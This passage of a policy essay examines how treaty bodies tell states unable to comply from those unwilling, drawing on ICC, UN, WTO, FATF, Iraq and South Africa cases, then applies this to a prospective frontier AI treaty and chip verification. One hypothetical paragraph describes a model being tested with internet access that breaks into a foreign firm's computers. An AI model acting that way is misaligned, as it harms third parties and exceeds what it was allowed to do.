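Putnam notes that a negotiator may misrepresent voluntary defection as involuntary, and presumes that concern for reputation limits this. A leader who often fails to deliver will find it harder to make the next deal. However, an honest leader who fails will face much the same difficulty, so it does little to distinguish honest leaders from dishonest ones.

### Three legal tests

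The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for the gravest crimes, such as genocide and war crimes, but under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created it, national courts have the first right to do so. If no state is acting, the ICC can take a case whatever the reason for their inaction. If a state is investigating or prosecuting, Article 17 bars the ICC from taking the case unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

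Article 17 of the Rome Statute has separate criteria for unwillingness and inability. To find a state unwilling, the judges consider whether it is shielding the suspect, has delayed without justification, or is running proceedings that are not independent or impartial. The last two count only if they are inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice. To find a state unable, the judges consider whether its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that the state cannot obtain the suspect or the evidence, or otherwise cannot carry out its proceedings.

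In the International Criminal Court's *The principle of complementarity in practice* (2003), twelve experts advised the court's first prosecutor that unwillingness would be harder to show than inability. A prosecutor has to infer unwillingness from circumstantial evidence, while a sign of inability such as a shortage of judges is easier to see. Alleging unwillingness also amounts to an accusation. The experts warned that unwillingness in one branch of government can create inability in another, as when the army obstructs an honest investigator.

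After the 2011 revolution, Libya wanted to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the fallen ruler, and Abdullah al-Senussi, a former head of military intelligence, both of whom the International Criminal Court had charged. The court's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (2013) found Libya unable to try Gaddafi. The judges had no doubt that the central government was doing all it could to get hold of him, but a militia in the town of Zintan was holding him. Libya had also failed to find him a lawyer or to show that it could protect witnesses.

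The outcome was different for Al-Senussi, who was in a government prison. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society*, the appeal judges unanimously confirmed in 2014 that Libya was neither unable nor unwilling to try him. Some of the coalition's members doubted that the trial would be fair. The appeal judges had explained that "unwilling" mainly concerns proceedings that let a suspect escape justice, so an unfair trial does not normally count unless it is so unfair that it is hardly a trial. The two Libyan cases are a good reason to judge ability separately for each obligation.

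The International Criminal Court's judges did not decide whether Libya was willing to prosecute Saif al-Islam Gaddafi genuinely, because either unwillingness or inability would have let the court take the case. A compliance body must decide whether a state is unwilling or unable, because it has to choose between penalising the state and helping it.

The burden of proof under Article 17 has been less clear. The experts of 2003 thought the prosecutor should normally have to prove that national proceedings were not genuine, because states deserve the benefit of the doubt and a party that alleges bad faith usually has to prove it. In the al-Senussi case, the International Criminal Court (2013) required a state that wants to keep a case to substantiate its claim. It added that a debate about willingness or ability is meaningful only when there is reason to doubt the national proceedings.

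The United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is firmer with states. Its eighteen independent experts monitor a 1966 treaty under which members must realise rights such as food, health and housing as far as their resources allow. In a 1999 comment on the right to food, the committee told states to distinguish inability from unwillingness. A state that claims to be unable for reasons beyond its control must prove it, and must also show that it asked for international help and did not get enough.

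The committee applied this approach to Spain in 2017, after a couple with two small children lost their rented home in Madrid and had nowhere to go. Spain pointed to a shortage of public housing during an economic crisis. The committee noted that the regional authorities had sold public housing to investment companies during those years, and found that Spain had not shown it had done all it could. The committee's findings do not bind states as a court judgment does.

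Some governments use a third test to justify force. They argue that a state under attack from an armed group abroad may strike the group without the consent of the country where it is based, if that country is unwilling or unable to stop it. Supporters say the right of self-defence would otherwise be useless against a group with a safe haven. Many other governments reject the doctrine. The United Nations Charter does not mention it, and the International Court of Justice has not adopted it.

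The state that wants to use force usually decides for itself whether the other state is unwilling or unable to act. In September 2014 the United States told the United Nations that Syria "cannot and will not" confront the Islamic State's strongholds. A month earlier, Syria's foreign minister had offered to cooperate against the group, provided that foreign governments coordinated any strikes with Syria. The United States had strong reasons not to work with Assad, but it reached its judgement without testing the offer. Ashley Deeks, a lawyer who has defended a version of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, proposed in 2012 that the attacked state should normally ask the other government to act first and give it time to respond.

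| Test | Who decides | Who has to prove what | What follows from inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17 of the Rome Statute | The court's judges | A state that wants to keep a case must substantiate its claim | The court may take the case, as it may if the state is unwilling |
| Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Independent experts | The state must prove that it is unable | The state may have an excuse |
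| Armed groups abroad | Usually the state that wants to use force | No agreed rule | Supporters say force is lawful, as it is if the state is unwilling |

Of the three tests, only the committee's lets a state benefit from being unable to comply, which is a good reason to make the state prove that it is unable. The state also holds most of the evidence. The International Criminal Court experts cite a case against Uruguay in which another United Nations committee said that the burden of proof could not fall on the accuser alone, because often only the government has the relevant information.

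But a very weak state may be the least able to prove that it can't comply. Aldova, for example, may have too few accountants to document the shortage. A compliance body that puts the burden of proof on the state should therefore accept rough evidence, as the ozone committee did when it pointed out that Russia could send estimates. Perhaps the body should also pay someone to collect the evidence.

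### Five signs and how they mislead

It is often easiest to start with how a state spends money on similar tasks. If Aldova runs a modern laboratory to certify its fruit exports, it can probably test for a solvent too. The International Criminal Court experts similarly suggest comparing a delay with normal delays in similarly complex cases in the same country. This avoids holding a poor state to a rich state's standard. But a foreign buyer may have paid for the fruit laboratory, and its staff may not know how to test for solvents. Energetic work can also mislead, since the experts warn that unusual haste may be a sign of a whitewash.

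Self-reporting seems to show good faith because it exposes a government to criticism. It is weaker evidence if the government expected someone else to find the breach, or if admitting the breach makes a grant possible, as it did for Russia, Belarus and Ukraine under the Montreal Protocol. Failure to report is also ambiguous, because many of the countries that did not report their use of ozone-depleting chemicals had no figures to report.

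Admitting inspectors is better evidence, because it is risky for a state with something to hide. For the same reason, the experts would count a refusal to admit trial observers against a state unless it could justify the refusal. But some governments may refuse access to protect other secrets, such as the location of their air defences, and some cannot grant it. Libya's central government, for example, could hardly have shown a visitor round the militia's prison in Zintan. Access also proves little if the state chooses which buildings the inspectors see.

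Concealment usually looks like the strongest evidence of unwillingness, because a state that cannot afford new machines has little reason to forge its records. But a state that conceals records may be hiding something else, such as corruption or military weakness, or junior officials may be hiding their failures from their own ministers. Gaps left by poor record-keeping can also look deliberate.

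A state's response to an offer of help tests its claim of inability more directly. If Berent says it has no suitable machines and then turns down free ones, the lack of machines was not its reason for failing to comply. The United Nations committee asks whether a state has rejected offers of resources without sufficient reason. But a government may refuse because it suspects the foreign engineers of spying or dislikes the conditions attached. Accepting help is weaker evidence than refusing it, since almost any state will take free machines. Acceptance is more telling if the offer is designed to put off states that do not need it. Helping a state also makes the helper somewhat less impartial. The experts worried that a prosecutor who had trained and advised a national court would find it difficult to criticise that court later.

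Several weak signs can together be strong evidence that a state is unwilling, but only if they are independent. Suppose a state is equally likely to be unable or unwilling, and it refuses inspectors, hides records and turns away foreign advisers. If an unwilling state is twice as likely as an unable one to do each of these things, three independent signs raise the odds of unwillingness to 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2). If all three come from a general habit of secrecy, they amount to one sign, and the odds may be little better than 2 to 1.

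The experts propose increasing scrutiny gradually. The prosecutor would rely on public sources and periodic checks while a state was open and cooperative, and gather evidence independently once warning signs appeared, comparing sources with different biases.

### South Africa opens its records

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by 1989. It dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but did not admit they had existed until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament. He then invited the IAEA to examine the former programme.

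Judged by concealment alone, South Africa would have looked unwilling to comply. It had been a member of the treaty for almost two years before it announced that it had built nuclear bombs, although it had no clear duty to report bombs that no longer existed. It had destroyed the weapon designs and many other documents before the announcement. The amount of enriched uranium it declared also appeared not to match the amount that inspectors calculated its plant should have produced.

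Inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, and visited sites they chose themselves. They also watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. This access allowed the agency to report later in 1993 that it had found no sign of missing material or of a continuing weapons programme.

Inspectors could check de Klerk's word by comparing the uranium South Africa had with the uranium it had probably made. Their findings fitted his government's motives, since South Africa had pulled out of the war in Angola, wanted to end its isolation and no longer had much use for the bombs. Openness of this kind is good evidence that a state has nothing left to hide, but a refusal to be open does not prove that a state is hiding something.

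### Iraq hides weapons it no longer has

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under inspection. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock that summer, along with many of the records. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots near one inspection team, and until 1995 the government denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

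By early 2003 Iraq was giving inspectors fairly prompt access to sites, but it could not account for all the weapons it had once made. An Iraqi air force document suggested that the country had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed. In February Hans Blix, the chief United Nations inspector, warned the Security Council not to assume that weapons existed because they were unaccounted for. The American and British governments assumed they did, and cited twelve years of obstruction as proof. The United States led an invasion in March.

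The American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles, only some old munitions from before 1991. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein seems to have obstructed inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons. He did not want Iran to know how weak he was, and he feared that inspectors would help his enemies find and kill him. That fear had some basis, since the United States had used the earlier inspections to spy on his government.

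Suppose an analyst thinks Iraq is equally likely to have weapons or not, and expects a government with weapons to obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time. If a government without weapons would obstruct them only 10 per cent of the time, obstruction raises the chance of weapons to 90 per cent. But if a frightened and secretive dictatorship would obstruct them 60 per cent of the time even without weapons, the chance rises only to 60 per cent. Analysts knew a great deal about how Iraq had behaved when it was hiding weapons, but very little about how it would behave if it had none.

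Once analysts expected Iraq to deceive them, even its efforts to comply looked suspicious. In 2002 American intelligence intercepted an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from Iraqi radio instructions, and the United States presented this as evidence of a cover-up. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured documents for the American military, later concluded that the regime had been trying to make sure it complied. An American presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had also attributed the lack of evidence for weapons to Iraqi concealment. Inspections cannot change analysts' minds if they draw the same conclusion whether or not evidence is found.

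Iraq was still unwilling in one important respect, because for years it defied the Security Council's order to cooperate and disclose everything. Its obstruction was strong evidence of that breach but much weaker evidence of hidden weapons. By 2003 Iraq was also partly unable to comply, because it had destroyed much of the proof that its weapons were gone. Some proof was still buried, and in the last weeks before the war inspectors watched Iraqis dig up the remains of more than a hundred bombs that the government said it had destroyed in 1991.

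The Security Council had good reason to make Iraq prove that it had disarmed, since Iraq had lied before and knew more than anyone else. Iraq's failure to prove this justified continued inspections, but it did not show that Iraq had weapons. On 7 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion began, Blix told the Council that the remaining work would take months.

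## Can an agreement be designed so that states reveal which kind they are?

Analysts misread Iraq's obstruction partly because they did not know how a government without weapons would behave. Governments negotiating a treaty can prepare for this problem by planning an offer that unable and unwilling states are likely to answer differently, so that a state's answer is evidence of which kind it is. Economists call this screening. Car insurers do it when they offer a cheaper policy to drivers who agree to pay the first $1,000 of any claim. Careful drivers expect few claims and tend to take the offer, while reckless drivers tend to pay more for full cover.

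### When an offer separates the two kinds

In a treaty, the offer can be help that comes with monitoring and milestones, the steps that a state must complete on time to keep receiving help. Let B be what the help is worth to a state. Let M be what monitoring costs it, including any profit it loses because inspectors can see what it is doing. The offer separates the two kinds of state if:

B(unable) > M(unable) and B(unwilling) < M(unwilling)

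An unable state then gains by accepting, and an unwilling one does better to refuse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that members offer free machines that cannot run on the solvent to states that let inspectors check that their factories use them. The machines are worth $30 million to Aldova and hosting inspectors costs it $5 million, so it accepts. Berent can already afford such machines but does not want to use them, so the free ones are worth only the $8 million it could get by selling them. Inspections would stop it from using the solvent, which earns it $20 million, so it refuses.

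The offer stops separating them if any of these numbers changes enough:

- Mimicry may be cheap. If inspectors check only that a country has a law and an office to enforce it, Berent can supply both for $2 million and go on using the solvent.
- The help may be worth taking for its own sake. Berent would accept $30 million in cash even if inspections cost it $20 million.
- Honest states may find the monitoring too intrusive. If Aldova's factories stand next to a missile base, it may refuse the machines to protect its military secrets, and look just like Berent.

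A penalty for refusing also weakens the test. If members threaten a $15 million penalty, Berent accepts, because it loses only $12 million by accepting. Its answer no longer distinguishes it from Aldova, but members may not mind, because Berent now has inspectors in its factories. The Montreal Protocol's members made a similar choice when they made Russia's grants conditional on data and on checks of factory closures.

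### What acceptance and missed milestones show

Real states will not divide perfectly, so members have to work with probabilities. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a state that has missed a deadline is unwilling. Unable states accept the offer 90 per cent of the time and unwilling ones 40 per cent. After accepting, unable states miss each milestone 30 per cent of the time and unwilling ones 80 per cent. These figures are invented too. They are easiest to follow by imagining 1,000 such states:

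| Stage | Unable states | Unwilling states | Chance that a state at this stage is unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the treaty's deadline | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Accepted the offer | 630 | 120 | 16% |
| Then missed one milestone | 189 | 96 | 34% |
| Then missed a second | 57 | 77 | 58% |

The chance that a state is unwilling to comply is 72 per cent if it refuses the offer at the start and 5 per cent if it accepts and meets its first milestone. Accepting makes a state less likely to be unwilling, but one missed milestone roughly cancels that effect. After two, the state is more likely to be unwilling than unable, though members who then treat it as unwilling will be wrong about four times in ten.

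The calculation assumes that misses are independent, meaning that missing one milestone makes an unable state no more likely to miss the next. If a flood closes Aldova's only port, the country may miss both milestones for the same reason, and the second miss adds little evidence about which kind of state it is. Late payment by donors has the same effect. Members can reduce this problem by choosing milestones that depend on different things, such as a law, a laboratory and a working machine, and by not counting a milestone as missed if the help for it never arrived.

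The results also depend on the guesses. If unwilling states accepted 80 per cent of the time, the chance that an accepting state was unwilling would be 28 per cent, barely below the 30 per cent at the start.

### When to switch from help to sanctions

Members can make two errors. They can sanction an unable state, which costs a, or go on helping an unwilling one, which costs b. Both are costs compared with the right response. If p is the chance that the state is unwilling, sanctions have an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and continued help has an expected cost of p × b. Sanctions are the better choice when p × b is larger than (1 − p) × a, which is the same as:

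p > a / (a + b)

The more harm a breach does, the larger b becomes and the less evidence members need before they switch. With the probabilities above, the rule gives these results:

| Cost of helping an unwilling state (b) | Threshold | When members should switch |
|---|---|---|
| One third of a | 75% | After three missed milestones |
| Equal to a | 50% | After two |
| Three times a | 25% | After one |
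| Nine times a | 10% | At once, even if the state accepts the offer |

In the last row, the danger is too great for members to wait for the test to work. The threshold was even lower, about 2 per cent, in the earlier example of the missing nerve gas, where waiting was fifty times as harmful as pressuring an honest state. Screening is therefore most useful when members can safely accept some delay.

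Nobody can measure a and b exactly, but governments can argue about which is larger and by roughly how much. The formula also gives a reason to start with mild penalties. Withholding the next instalment of a grant harms an unable state less than a trade ban would, so a is smaller. If the mild penalty would still get an unwilling state to comply, members can impose it on weaker evidence that the state is unwilling.

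### Letting states name what they cannot do

Slow customs offices do much less harm than hidden weapons, so the World Trade Organization could be patient with them. Its Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures, took effect in February 2017 after two-thirds of the WTO's 164 members had accepted it, according to TFA Facility's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*. Under the text reproduced in TFA Database's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, each developing country can sort its own duties into three categories: A for duties it can carry out at once, B for those that need more time, and C for those that need both time and outside help.

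A country that puts a duty in Category C must say what help it needs. Developing countries have up to two and a half years from the agreement's start to work with donors and set a final date for carrying out the duty. The least developed countries, which the United Nations lists as the poorest, have about five and a half years. A country that misses its deadline for setting a date and doesn't ask for more time must carry out the duty within a year of that deadline.

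If a country expects to miss its date, the procedure becomes stricter with each delay:

1. The country warns the other members, explains the delay and proposes a new date. It receives up to 18 months automatically, or three years if it is one of the least developed.
2. For a longer or second extension, it needs the approval of a committee of WTO members.
3. If the committee refuses and the country maintains that it still cannot carry out a Category C duty, five independent experts examine its claim. They have 120 days to make a recommendation, and other members cannot bring a dispute over that duty in the meantime.

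The categories are a weak screen at first. A government that wants to keep its customs offices slow, perhaps because officials collect bribes there, can put a duty in Category B and wait. Category C is less attractive to it because foreign advisers and new software may make bribes harder to collect. A list of specific needs is also easier to check than a general claim of poverty. A country that repeatedly claims it lacks capacity eventually has to convince experts, but an honest country that needs one short extension faces almost no scrutiny.

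The text in the TFA Database is also unusually generous. A developing country that still lacks the capacity to carry out a duty is exempt until it acquires that capacity. But donors agree only to "facilitate" help on terms that both sides accept, so a country may wait a long time. The wait gives exporters' governments a reason to pay for the help, since their exporters' goods are stuck at the border.

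### Two lists for weak financial controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards for stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It puts more pressure on states than the WTO does over customs. Evaluators rate each country's laws and how well they work. A government with poor ratings typically has a year or more to fix the problems before FATF lists the country, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025).

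The "grey list" is for countries whose governments have committed to an action plan with deadlines, and the "black list" is for those that have not done enough and are not cooperating. FATF asks governments to make their banks apply extra checks to black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. By late October 2026 it was calling for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only extra checks for Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

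Few governments would choose the black list, so making the commitment reveals little about them. Their actions afterwards are better evidence. In June 2026 FATF (2026) judged that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had largely completed their plans. It called for visits to check that the reforms were in use and that the political commitment would last, and it removed all four from the list in October. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, had taken four years. Sending reports is weaker evidence, because it takes little effort and almost any government can do it. Iran sent five in 2024 and 2025 without material changes, according to a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026).

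FATF also considers why a country is late. Haiti and Cameroon have missed every deadline, but both are still making progress and remain on the grey list. FATF acknowledged Haiti's efforts during a social, economic and security crisis, which probably affects all its milestones at once. FATF was less sympathetic to Vietnam, which it put on notice in October for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Reuters).

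The grey list can hurt governments that have agreed to reform. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared money flows into the same countries shortly before and after listing. They estimate that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Bank inflows fell by about 2.1 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and 0.9 per cent in advanced ones. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list.

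Other estimates range from almost nothing to several times as much. The Basel Institute cites an International Monetary Fund paper that found an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6 per cent of GDP, while Lagarda and Verastegui review several studies that found little or no effect. The effect is hard to isolate because FATF lists countries with weak controls, which banks may already be avoiding. Lagarda and Verastegui looked for a sudden change in money flows when FATF published its decision, which makes their estimate more credible than a comparison of listed and unlisted countries. But they measured money moving through legal channels and did not test whether listing reduces money laundering.

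FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries, and it discourages them from cutting off whole classes of customers. But banks want to avoid risk and paperwork, and the European Union and Britain use both lists when they compile their own lists of high-risk countries. A government that has accepted an action plan may therefore receive some of the treatment meant for one that has refused. In terms of the screening condition, banks make accepting a plan more burdensome for states that are unable to comply.

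The financial pressure seems to change laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led banks to move resources elsewhere and significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. But a government can pass a law without enforcing it. According to a 2025 study cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether a country's system works, so compliance should be harder to fake.

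FATF has also made its process easier on poor countries. In October 2024 it decided to prioritize its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will review a least developed country only if it agrees that the country poses a significant risk, and may then allow it two years to make progress before deciding whether to list it. FATF (2024) expects the changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. This is consistent with the sanction threshold, because weak controls in a small financial system usually do less harm elsewhere, so members can give these countries more time.

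### Paying to break a rule

An escape clause lets a state suspend an obligation for a while without leaving the agreement. If using the clause costs nothing, every government under pressure will use it. A price discourages governments that only want a small advantage. If the price is $10 million for a year, a government that would lose $25 million by complying during a recession will pay it, but one that would gain $4 million by cheating will not.

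WTO rules include a clause of this kind. Members may raise a tariff temporarily if a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry, but they are supposed to offer the exporting countries compensation. If they cannot agree, the exporters may retaliate, though generally not in the tariff's first three years. The United States used the clause to raise steel tariffs in 2002. It removed them the following year, after the WTO ruled that they did not meet the clause's conditions and the European Union threatened to retaliate. Downs gives a similar explanation for GATT's weak penalties, which were mild enough for governments to break a rule in an emergency and accept the penalty.

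An escape clause reveals how much a state wants to break the rule, but not whether it can comply. Berent would pay $10 million to keep earning $20 million, while Aldova might not have the money. A cash price therefore favours rich states that are unwilling to comply. Members could instead require a state that uses the clause to accept extra inspections or make deeper cuts later, which Berent would dislike more than Aldova would. They could also limit how long a state may use the clause and require it to explain publicly what has changed.

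Even an imperfect escape clause may be better than none, because it gives a government an alternative to lying or withdrawing. Canada might have stayed in the Kyoto Protocol if it could have bought more time at an acceptable price. But such a clause only makes sense for breaches whose harm members can tolerate for a year or two, so it would not suit a ban on nerve gas.

### When failure brings money

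Any programme that helps states because they have failed to comply gives them a reason not to comply. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the consequences. Downs warns that such a programme can also tempt states that now comply to stop.

Suppose that Aldova would save $4 million by closing its laboratory, and that a replacement costs $10 million. Closing the laboratory gains Aldova $4 million if donors pay for the replacement, but loses it $6 million if it has to pay for the replacement itself. Aldova loses money whenever it has to pay more than 40 per cent of the replacement cost. A government that really is poor may be unable to pay such a share in cash, but it might be able to contribute staff and buildings, or repay donors later.

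Members can also avoid rewarding failure by offering help before anyone breaks a rule. The Basel Institute notes that a country on FATF's grey list may receive more help with its reforms, and argues that donors should provide this help sooner to keep the country off the list. It is doubtful that listing brings a net reward, since Lagarda and Verastegui cite evidence that countries receive less development aid and multilateral lending overall while they are on the list. Moral hazard is also less of a concern when a government had little control over its incapacity, as after an earthquake or a foreign invasion.

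States can exaggerate their incapacity without making themselves any less capable. WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, although other members may object. A country that declares itself developing can also choose which customs obligations to postpone. Its negotiator may reasonably ask for more time than the country needs, because any later extension would have to be justified.

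One way to discourage this is to give each state a limited number of extensions. Suppose a treaty has ten duties and lets a state postpone three. Aldova would use its extensions on the duties it lacks the equipment to perform, since using one elsewhere would leave it in breach. Berent would use them on the duties it most dislikes, but it would still have to carry out the other seven. Very poor states may need more than three, so members could give a larger allowance to countries on the United Nations list of the least developed. A government cannot join that list just by calling itself poor.

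### Will the test apply to powerful states?

A powerful state can retaliate against those that sanction it, which makes a mistaken sanction more harmful. This increases a in the formula and so raises the threshold, giving members a prudent reason to wait for more evidence. But if they always wait, weak states will face sanctions for conduct that strong ones get away with, and will have good reason to call the test unfair.

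Critics make this charge against FATF. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) argues that its listing process is biased and falls disproportionately on developing countries. At the time of the Basel Institute's article, more than half the countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa. None of the G7 countries that founded FATF was on the list in June 2026. Neither was Russia, although FATF had suspended its membership in 2023 over the war in Ukraine.

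Some of this difference may reflect real differences in financial controls. An alliance with a great power does not guarantee protection from listing, since FATF put Turkey and the Philippines, both treaty allies of the United States, on its grey list in 2021. But neither country is itself a great power, so their cases are weak evidence of how FATF would treat one.

FATF's decision to prioritise its own members and rich countries should help. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, wants FATF to go further. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), he calls for higher standards for the international financial centres that continue to handle illicit money.

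Treaty members can limit favouritism by deciding the milestones, how many misses trigger consequences, and what those consequences are before they know who will fail. They can also have independent experts decide whether a state has missed a milestone, and make the first penalty automatic unless members vote to stop it. A powerful state may still refuse both the help and the penalty. Its refusal would be fairly strong evidence that it is unwilling to comply, but the other members might not be able to do much in response.

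## Why might states fail to meet their obligations under an AI agreement?

As of December 2026, no treaty restricts how states or companies develop the most capable AI systems (frontier AI). Governments have agreed on a human rights convention, two United Nations bodies that study and discuss AI, and some early arrangements between the United States and China. Binding limits remain proposals, but we can already see how states might fail to meet them.

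### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that works mainly on human rights, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the convention promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in mid-June. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe states. The European Union ratified it in May 2026 but does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council. In mid-2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, gave no date of entry into force for the EU. The convention excludes national defence and does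 not limit how powerful an AI system may be.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel to assess research on AI and a yearly dialogue for governments to compare their AI policies. Neither can make binding rules, and both exclude military AI.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced a November dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include ways of testing advanced models before release, according to a speech carried by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents then met in Shenzhen and disagreed about regulation. Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation,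 while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. If an officer has ten seconds to approve a target that software has chosen, one government could call that human involvement and the other could call it a formality. Chayes and Chayes would call this ambiguous language, which lets a state fall short without clearly violating the agreement.

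### Five duties and how states could fail to meet them

Proposals for binding limits vary in strictness, but several duties recur in them.

| Duty | What an unable state would lack | What an unwilling state would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Register AI chips and track where they go | Inspectors, a database, customs officers who recognise the chips | A hidden reserve of compute, or income from smuggling |
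| Report large training runs | Staff who can tell training from other work, and a law that makes companies disclose it | A more capable model before its rivals know about it |
| Oversee AI companies | Expert evaluators, and legal power over foreign firms | Faster growth for its own companies |
| Secure model weights | Computer security that can stop another state's spies | Lower costs, or cover for passing a model to an ally |
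| Admit inspectors | Control over the sites, and a safe way to protect trade secrets | Secrecy for a banned project |

A state's claim that it was unable to comply would be more believable for some obligations than for others. A state without large data centres, for example, would have to do almost nothing to comply with a limit on the size of training runs.

Securing a model's weights is much harder. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Even a rich state may fail to protect them from a skilled foreign intelligence service. It would then be in breach of the agreement as well as the victim of a theft, possibly by another member.

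Some states' willingness to comply would also depend on what other states do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Such a state resembles the fishing nations that ignored catch limits because they expected their competitors to ignore them too. Good verification might persuade such a state to comply without a grant or a penalty, but it would not persuade a state that wants a lead whether or not its rivals comply.

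### When a government does not know what is happening

Suppose a foreign company builds a data centre with 10,000 AI chips in Aldova, the poor state with few inspectors, because electricity is cheap there. A cloud provider runs the building and rents out its computing power over the internet. The customers may never visit Aldova, and the responsible ministry may know little more than how much electricity the building uses. The customers' own governments may know even less, because no chips have crossed their borders.

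The most advanced American chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but Chinese companies can also rent computing power in overseas data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. Four days later Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed", but it was too early to know whether the restrictions were working. Data centre operators can't comply unless they know who their customers are, and a customer can conceal its identity by renting through a subsidiary or a reseller.

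Chinese companies that rent these chips break no promise China has made, so the restrictions are export controls and not a response to non-compliance. But the case shows a weakness in any treaty that requires each member to count only the chips on its own territory, because those counts would have missed the compute that Chinese companies rented elsewhere. Negotiators could instead require reports from both the state that hosts the chips and the customer's home state, and an investigation when the reports do not match.

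Governments also rely on private developers to report what their models are doing, and developers may find out late. Suppose a company in Berent, the richer state, tests a new model with internet access. The model breaks into a foreign firm's computers, and the company notices only when it reviews its records two months later.

If a treaty required Berent to report such incidents within a week, Berent would be in breach before any official knew there was something to report. The new channel between the United States and China has the same limitation, since each government can warn the other only about incidents it has noticed. Neither Berent nor the company is short of money, so poverty would not explain this inability. But the failure might partly be a choice if the company could have reviewed its records sooner or tested the model without internet access.

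Governments have even less control over models whose weights are already public. Anyone can copy them, run them privately or train them further, and no government can recall the copies. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest monitoring how people use a model by keeping its weights inside a closely watched data centre. This cannot work once the weights are public. A duty to prevent all misuse of published models would therefore put almost every state in breach. A duty to stop companies from publishing dangerous new models is more realistic, though a state could not undo even one failure.

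### What verification can show

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor, whereas a hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and several small ones can increasingly work together as one. Inspectors could begin with simple methods: visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

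A trusted server could also check roughly where a new chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. However, the chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and someone who extracts the key can make another device answer from the approved location.

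Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing from its location alone. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of the work its chips do. Inspectors check the register, for example by rerunning some of the work on machines that both sides trust, and then assess whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a banned training run.

A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, about 4.4 million are unaccounted for, which is enough for a banned training run that needs 4 million. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent, fewer than 0.9 million are unaccounted for, which is too few. But five such data centres would together have enough unaccounted-for chip-hours for the run if they could train one model together.

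Scher and Thiergart think limits on the connections between chips are a promising way to prevent this. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link can carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger updates that chips must share to train a model together.

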